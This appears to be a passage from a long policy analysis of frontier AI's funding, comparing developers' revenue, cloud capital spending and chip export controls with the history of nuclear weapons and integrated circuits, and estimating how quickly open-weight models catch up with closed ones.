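In two years, Anthropic's customers went from paying about a tenth of its costs to nearly all of them. The company still reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are debts that turn into shares. As its valuation rose, the shares it owed became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

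OpenAI depends on investors much more. It expects its spending to exceed its cash receipts by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, Dina reports. The shortfall was $8 billion in 2025, and OpenAI had originally forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The forecasts come from a report by The Information, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

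OpenAI also expects its revenue to roughly triple, from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If these forecasts hold and customers pay promptly, their payments will cover about 44 percent of the company's cash spending in 2026 and 72 percent in 2027. OpenAI had earlier forecast that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

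### What investors' money is for

Investors have given Anthropic much more money than it has used. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It raised another $107.3 billion in November 2026, including $81.3 billion from its first public share sale, the largest on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

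Anthropic holds so much cash because of the compute it has already agreed to buy. Its purchase and lease commitments come to about $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About $69.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's run rate, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and roughly $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030. After those twelve months, the commitments average around $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic therefore cannot pay for them out of sales unless sales keep growing, and sales also have to cover staff and other costs.

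Some of these contracts are flexible. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel a lease with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Under contracts without such a clause, Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computing power. Many of its customers, however, can cut their spending at any time. Five customers, which Anthropic does not name, brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

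Many of the investors also supply Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). In November, Alphabet, Microsoft and four chip companies bought the shares in a separate $26 billion placement. Critics call such arrangements circular deals because the companies invest money in Anthropic and receive it back as sales.

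Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but those companies were mostly reselling Claude to their own cloud customers and keeping a fee. The criticism of circular deals therefore does not show that demand for Claude is artificial. The deals do link the companies' fortunes, however. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon could lose money on its Anthropic shares and lose a large buyer of its computing capacity.

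### The companies that build the data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend much more on AI than the developers do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' own guidance for capital expenditure in 2026, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The total is $720–740 billion: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. This includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and most of the computing capacity serves uses other than training frontier models.

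American nuclear spending averaged about $200 billion a year between 1940 and 1996, at today's prices. The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is more than three times that, although it buys assets they can rent out. OpenAI's expected cash burn for the year is slightly larger than the total cost of the Manhattan Project at today's prices.

Until recently the four companies could pay for all of this from their existing businesses. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report, their operations brought in $401.7 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, and they spent $257.4 billion on capital investment. In the same months of 2026, they brought in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion. Much of the money came from people who were not buying AI, including advertisers on Google and Facebook and shoppers on Amazon.

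By the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure had overtaken cash from operations at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was minus $45.2 billion that quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

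Outside investors are covering the difference. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta was considering a $95 billion share sale. The four companies and the software company Oracle also issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same report cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate.

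Cloud customers are also spending more. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39 percent, to $46 billion. But a chip bought in 2026 has to earn back its cost over several years, so these sales do not yet show whether the investment will be profitable.

### How much governments pay

Government contracts are a small part of Anthropic's revenue, judging by its court filings. In March 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, the company's head of public-sector sales said it expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. At the time, $150 million was about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

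Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue from defence work might be at risk. Even $900 million would be under 3 percent of what it earned in the first nine months of the year. Neither figure includes civilian agencies or sales to defence contractors, so the full government share is higher. That share can also change quickly. Anthropic's run rate from public-sector customers rose fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown.

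### What cheaper competition does to a race

A simple model shows why it matters who pays. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the two sides' levels of armament, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g.

Each equation gives the rate at which one side's level changes. The number k measures how strongly each side reacts to its rival, and a measures how strongly cost holds a side back, an effect that grows with that side's own level. The last term, g, stands for motives that would lead a side to arm even if its rival had nothing.

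For AI, x and y can represent two rivals' investment in frontier models. Sales reduce the drag on that investment because revenue from one model helps pay for the next.

Suppose that k = 0.6, a = 1 and g = 10 on both sides. The race settles when neither side's level is changing. Because the two sides are identical, x equals y at that point, so 0.6x − x + 10 = 0 and each side settles at 25. In general, each side settles at g/(a − k) if a is larger than k.

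Now suppose that reinvested revenue cuts the drag, a, from 1 to 0.7. Each side then settles at 10/0.1 = 100. The 30 percent fall in drag quadruples the resting level because that level depends on the gap between a and k, which shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. If a falls to 0.5, the reaction to the rival outweighs the drag and neither side settles. Starting from zero, each side then passes 100 after about 7 units of time and 1,000 after about 24.

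If one side has commercial revenue and an a of 0.7, while the other depends on its government and has an a of 1, the first settles at about 47 and the second at about 38. The second is well above 25, although its own costs have not changed, because it is reacting to a rival that can afford more.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. The equations also leave out several things that restrain real developers. Returns may fall, so each improvement costs more than the last. If we represent this with a small extra drag of 0.001x², even the race with a = 0.5 settles, at about 162. Scarce chips and electricity also limit how fast either side can grow, however much money it has. A rival's better model can take away a developer's customers, which would increase both the developer's drag and its wish to respond.

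Investors may also withdraw. The model treats the drag, a, as fixed, but for a company that spends more than it earns, the drag depends on whether investors still expect future profits. If two sides had settled at 100 and a suddenly returned to 1, both would fall back towards 25.

### Whether a market downturn could stop the race

Commercial revenue helps keep the AI race going whether or not any government wants it to, but it does not yet cover the full cost. Anthropic's customers nearly cover its current operating costs, but they do not yet pay for the capacity it has ordered. OpenAI's customers pay less than half of its costs, and the companies that build data centres have begun to rely on new shares and debt. A fall in investors' confidence could therefore slow the race even without a treaty.

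Investors became more cautious in autumn 2026. Worry about debt and slow returns led to a worldwide selloff in technology shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), and some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had reportedly found only about $15 billion by early December.

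Spending barely changed, however. The four companies' combined guidance for 2026 moved from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut $5 billion because other companies delivered late, not because it was short of money. Anthropic completed its record share sale three weeks after the market fall. Investors would now pay less for AI companies, but they were still willing to fund them.

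A deeper downturn would probably affect data centre construction first. If lenders and shareholders refused to provide more money, cloud companies would have to cut construction to what their other businesses could pay for. Developers would then get less new compute, and would not receive some of what they had already ordered. Anthropic's filing lists the risk that some of its partners may fail to raise the money for the chips they have promised.

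Even so, the leading developers could continue for some time. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the commitments due over the following twelve months. OpenAI had more than $100 billion, enough for over two years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2027. Existing data centres would also keep running, because a company that has already paid for a chip gains from renting it out at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep. Compute could become cheaper in a downturn, which would help whoever still had money.

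A downturn would also restrain the two sides unevenly. A country whose developers depended on private investors would slow down, while a rival whose government paid for AI directly could carry on. Under a treaty, each side gives something up on condition that the other does too. A downturn sets no such condition, and any restraint it causes ends as soon as investors regain confidence.

### Integrated circuits and a change of funder

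Governments might also become buyers if private money ran out. The source of a technology's funding can change, as it did with early integrated circuits, although in that case it shifted from the state to the market.

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and the connections between them on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby built one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version that was easier to manufacture. The first circuits cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, so makers of ordinary electronics had little reason to buy them.

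Two government programmes bought integrated circuits in large numbers at high prices. The Air Force needed a small, light and reliable guidance computer for Minuteman II, an improved version of its nuclear-armed ICBM, and NASA needed one for the Apollo spacecraft. Texas Instruments was a main supplier to Minuteman, and Fairchild was an early supplier to Apollo. These purchases let the manufacturers learn to make the circuits more cheaply and with fewer defects.

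The economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) records how the market for American integrated circuits shifted from government to commercial buyers. In 1962, military and space programmes bought all American production, worth about $4 million, at an average price of $50 per circuit. By 1968 the average price was $2.33, production was worth about $312 million, and the government's share had dropped to 37 percent. Computer makers and other commercial customers bought most of the rest.

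Government spending grew, but commercial demand grew faster. The government's 37 percent share in 1968 was worth about $115 million, nearly thirty times what it had spent in 1962. Spending on a dedicated strategic weapon had helped to pay for a general-purpose technology when it was too expensive for anyone else, and commercial demand later made that support unnecessary.

Frontier AI would have to move the other way, from private to public funding, and at a much greater cost. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes for compute and other commitments over twelve months is about three-quarters of what the United States plans to spend on nuclear forces in an average year. Congress could afford to take over the bills of one developer, or perhaps two, if it considered them as important as the nuclear arsenal.

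Replacing all the private money would be far harder. A 2021 CBO projection estimated that nuclear forces would cost $634 billion over ten years and take up 6.0 to 8.5 percent of national defence spending, according to the Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises*. That implies a defence budget of very roughly $900 billion a year, not much more than the four technology companies' capex in 2026. A government rescue would therefore probably leave a smaller race, in which a few developers worked mainly for the state. Their budgets would depend on annual appropriations, so Congress could slow them by voting them less money.

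## How fast capability spreads

Money determines how fast a leading developer can move, but how long it stays ahead depends on how soon others can match it. A capability spreads when more developers or states obtain it, whereas adoption means that users put it to work. A Brazilian hospital that subscribes to Claude has adopted frontier AI, but Brazil has not obtained a frontier model.

### Nine nuclear states in sixty-one years

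Nuclear weapons spread slowly. Eight of today's nine holders followed the United States, on average one every seven or eight years.

| Holder today | First weapon | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Test, July 1945 | 0 |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | Test, August 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | Test, October 1952 | 7 |
| France | Test, February 1960 | 15 |
| China | Test, October 1964 | 19 |
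| Israel | Built in secret, 1967 | 22 |
| India | Test, May 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | Test, May 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | Test, October 2006 | 61 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and Pakistan could probably have built one about a decade before it tested. South Africa also had six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

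Forecasters expected many more nuclear states than emerged. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear capability by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight candidates and suggested that the cost of acquiring the weapons might fall by a factor of two to five. Of the eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

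Much of the early delay came from the scarcity of fissile material and the size of the plants needed to produce it, and less came from secrecy. Soviet spies obtained the American plutonium design during the war, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years, largely because it had to produce the plutonium.

By the 1960s many industrial countries could have overcome these obstacles, so Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most of them stayed non-nuclear by choice. The superpowers offered to protect allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under nuclear safeguards. Countries that defied these limits risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks a norm mattered even more, because once nearly every country had joined the Non-Proliferation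 Treaty, most governments saw little use in having the bomb.

That bargain would be harder to offer for AI. A state that gave up nuclear weapons for an American security guarantee lost a weapon it hoped never to use. If it gave up frontier AI, it would also lose products and income, which a security guarantee does not replace.

### How AI passes from one developer to another

AI capability most often spreads through the sale of access, which allows wide use of a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A government that relies on a foreign company's API has the capability only as long as the company and the company's own government allow it.

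Published research spreads the ability to build models. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and every leading developer has built on it. Companies now publish less about their best work, but rivals can still learn a lot from seeing that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method to itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its training method. According to *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores about 4.3 months after o1-preview.

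Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The Manhattan Project could keep many of its scientists on guarded, remote sites, but AI companies recruit from all over the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. It argues that removing them all would send that talent abroad and weaken the companies.

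Publishing a model's weights spreads the finished model itself. A company may do this because it cannot serve everyone who wants the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so it can reach users whom Moonshot could not serve. Other companies give weights away to sell something else. Nvidia hopes to sell more chips, while Alibaba and Google want to draw customers to their cloud services, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

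These motives can change, and developers may then withhold weights or publish them later. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept those of their successor, Muse Spark, private. RedMonk found that developers were waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's ability. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's API price is $40 per million output tokens, so ten billion tokens of answers would cost $400,000, plus the cost of the questions. That is far less than a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, although the developer still needs chips and a capable base model.

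Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress came from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it the widely assumed explanation, but several leading Chinese developers deny it. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms using Chinese models. American developers base their complaints on their terms of service because lawyers disagree on whether copyright protects model weights. They have also begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful as training material, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October.

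The last channel is theft. A government whose spies stole the plans for a bomb still had to build a plutonium industry, whereas whoever steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. They consider it implausible that any American developer could secure its weights against a rival superpower, and say even trying could take years of extreme effort.

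### How far behind open-weight models are

The spread of capability is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

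The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of them. This is a generous test, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

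The measured lag between closed and open models depends on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them to public tests. Private tests may also exaggerate the lag somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

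*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same pattern in an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

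Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cybersecurity skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that later open models may not repeat the large jump that closed models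 made in April 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over every day since January | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
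| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives a newer, shorter figure second-hand. It reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka found open models were mostly two to six months behind on the day their weights came out. Measuring on release day makes the lag look small, because it grows until another open model appears. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind by 3 December 2026.

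All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open models match. They don't measure how long open models will take to match today's closed models, which nobody can measure until it happens.

### Why four months and four years do not compare

A four-month lag in AI and the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests measure different things, so comparing them does not show that AI spreads twelve times as fast.

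The Soviet Union took four years to reach a fixed milestone, a nuclear explosion. An open-weight lag measures how far one developer trails another while both keep improving. If the frontier improves by v points a year and a follower is L years behind, the follower is about v × L points short. At 12 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 4 points. If progress speeds up to 36 points a year, the same lag is a gap of 12 points. A lag can therefore stay constant in months while the follower falls further behind in ability.

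The two measurements also start at different points. The nuclear one starts at the American test, which took place almost as soon as the first bomb was ready. Epoch's starts when a company releases a model, but companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. The true gap to the frontier is then longer than the published one by the length of the delay.

The nuclear interval measures how long it took a second state to build its first device, while the open-weight lag measures how long it takes for almost everyone to have a capability. In 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded one device and the United States held about 170 warheads. The Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the chips, in any country, can run as many copies as those chips allow on the same day.

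### Keeping a lead and denying a capability

The best AI model at any moment costs more to train than the best model before it, but once a developer has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. For this reason, Helen Toner thinks, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that a policy aimed at the frontier, such as limiting who can train the very best models, can work for longer than one aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

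She compares this to an imaginary kind of nuclear technology in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Some parts of real nuclear technology did get cheaper, as centrifuges use far less electricity than the gas-diffusion plants that preceded them, but the critical mass is set by physics and did not change.

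AISI's tests give some idea of how quickly the price of a fixed AI capability falls. For each pair of models, the researchers used the developers' advertised prices to compare costs on the tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months newer, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Two pairs are too few to give a rate, but they show that the size of the fall can vary widely. The figures cover only the price of running a model, not of training one.

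The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also shrinks. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

If the cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, a policy of denial can delay its spread but not prevent it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a capability costs $500 million to reproduce when it first appears and that the cost halves every six months. After about four and a half years it costs $1 million, which a small organisation could afford. If export controls multiply everyone else's costs by k, they delay access by the halving time multiplied by log₂ k. Doubling the costs adds six months, and even a tenfold increase adds only about twenty months.

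A policy of staying ahead, by contrast, can keep a rival behind for as long as the controls last. If the same controls hold the rival to half the leader's compute, it reaches each new level of capability about six months after the leader, or sooner if its budget is growing. The rival can still do next year what the leader does now, so the lead is worth having only if the leader can use those months.

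Toner proposes treating the time before fixed capabilities spread as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. Operators of power and water systems could repair their software, for example, and DNA suppliers could screen orders for dangerous sequences. She supports modest delays, such as keeping a frontier model's weights private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer.

The buffer may be too short for the repairs, as Toner concedes. Defenders need time to install a repair even after they have written it. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for about $1,000 each.

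### The case for guarding chips and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep terrorists and small hostile states from using AI to design pathogens or cripple infrastructure. They want governments to control advanced AI chips much as they control enriched uranium, and to secure the weights of the most dangerous models.

Chips are the counterpart of fissile material in this plan. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip and its recipient, and would have to report every resale. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were there, and sealed cameras would monitor them between visits. A chip can also determine roughly which country it is in by timing signals to several known landmarks. Its built-in software could shut it down if someone moved it. For model weights, the proposal includes tighter security inside companies and an international ban on publishing any model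 with the skills of an expert virologist.

Those who make this case cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks as evidence that compute largely determines ability. They infer that a group without chips will have weak AI.

That correlation compares models with one another and does not show that the compute needed for a given ability stays constant. Toner objects that if the requirement falls, officials must track ever smaller groups of chips to deny the same capability. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but far more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier training run may need. A group with few chips can also download an open-weight model instead of training one.

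Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any single barrier to stop capability from spreading, but a ban on publishing model weights would close the easiest route. The ban would have to bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to agree out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did over nuclear materials, because terrorists threaten every government.

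Their plan also does little to help a country deny AI to its main rival. They advise against trying to be the only state with capable AI and suggest competing over chip production and drones instead. So even strong advocates of nuclear-style controls do not expect those controls to stop a superpower from getting capable AI.

### American chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back a superpower, China, solely by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to it. The main test, revised in 2023, is a chip's total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H200, which performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800.

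In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 that let officials consider licences case by case for chips with a performance score under 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The exporter could ship China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score well above the ceiling and remained barred. The Chinese government also impeded sales, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and its customs officers initially turned H200s away.

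Smugglers supply some of the chips that exporters can't sell under licence. In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a single developer could gather 140,000 chips in one place, they would make up a sizeable share of a frontier cluster.

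Chinese companies have also rented computing time on Nvidia chips they could not import, from data centres elsewhere in Asia that had bought the chips legally. By late November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu had postponed releases because it lacked chips, while Asian data centres had idle capacity.

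Chinese-made chips are the remaining substitute. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the processing performance of Nvidia's H200 on paper, but China cannot buy the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which makes the chip hard to produce in large volumes. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek is adopting Ascend chips, which requires moving its programs from Nvidia's software platform to Huawei's.

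It is hard to tell whether all this has widened the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that a lag of three to six months in September might grow to nine. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. However, the index's method had recently changed in ways that hurt Chinese models' scores, and American developers had blocked some distillation in the same months. Raschka, who uses an older index with a fixed method, found a much smaller gap. According to the LessWrong analysis, the gap was narrowest in January 2025, more than two years after the controls began, and has widened since. This is consistent with controls taking effect slowly, as companies use up the chips they already have, but also with American companies simply outspending their rivals.

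By any of these estimates, the controls have delayed China by months, which supports Toner's distinction. They may help the United States keep a lead, but they have not denied China any capability for long. Their value therefore depends on how big a lead is enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian suspects that the answer depends more on how threatening China seems than on any benchmark, in which case no measured lead would feel sufficient.

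### Adoption through the economy

A lead of a few months matters less if power comes from how widely a country uses a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies raise productivity over decades, as one sector after another adopts them, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads them furthest through its economy. He rejects the theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

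Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, the science-based industry of the day, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely through its economy. In his account, a few brilliant laboratories were not enough, and the outcome depended on a broad supply of people with the skills to apply the technology.

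A country that adopts AI faster can overcome a rival's head start. Suppose country A gets a new model and starts using it in another 5 percent of its economy each year. Country B gets an equivalent model six months later but manages 10 percent a year. One year after A gets its model, both countries have reached 5 percent, and B is ahead from then on.

Open weights complicate the race because a country can adopt models it did not make. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. @IT takes this figure from RedMonk, which took it from another institute, and the figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. If it is even roughly right, firms outside China get much of the benefit of Chinese models. RedMonk also says that many customers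 only need a model that is good enough, and that open models passed that point between April and July 2026.

Ding's theory therefore implies that being first is worth little in itself. The theory applies less clearly to a technology that speeds up research, including research on its successors. If superintelligence would accelerate all future military innovation, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a lead of months could decide the outcome before adoption had time to matter. Ding's cases can't show whether this would happen, because neither machine tools nor electricity could do research.

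### Adoption by armed forces

Unlike an economy, an army may have to fight an enemy before it has finished adapting. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), predicts who will adopt a military innovation from what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it.

Innovations that are expensive but need little reorganisation favour rich, established powers. Nuclear weapons were close to this type. They cost a great deal, but air forces could carry the first ones in bombers much like those they already flew. Cheap innovations that require a new way of fighting favour newcomers, because old organisations resist changes that threaten their leaders and routines. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the United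 States and Japan had learned to use massed carrier aircraft far better than Britain.

Commercial sales push AI towards the cheap end of Horowitz's scale, since a ministry can license a model or download an open one for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Horowitz similarly predicted in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, that if civilian companies drove AI forward, military uses would spread quickly and the first country to have them would keep its advantage only briefly. He expected the advantage to last longer the more a capability depended on military research alone.

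Reorganisation is then the harder part. To get much from a model that reads intelligence reports, an army that already has the weights must still connect the model to its classified data, decide which officers may act on its conclusions, and retrain or dismiss the staff who used to write the summaries. By this reasoning, a country could be first to build the best model and still gain less from it than a rival six months behind but quicker to change how its forces work.

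## When one model serves civilian and military users

A bank, a hospital and an army can all license the same commercial AI model, and the developer makes most of the decisions about what each may do with it, through contracts, model safeguards and checks on its customers. The American government made these decisions for nuclear technology, through secrecy law and separate plants. It intervened against Anthropic twice in 2026, first because it considered the company's limits on military use too strict, and then because the company might have allowed foreigners to do too much with its models.

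### How American law separated bombs from power stations

Officials usually classify information piece by piece, after deciding that its release would do harm. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made an exception for nuclear weapons by creating a category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version of the Act, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until officials declassify it. As written, the rule applies even to a physicist who works out a bomb design alone, without government money or documents.

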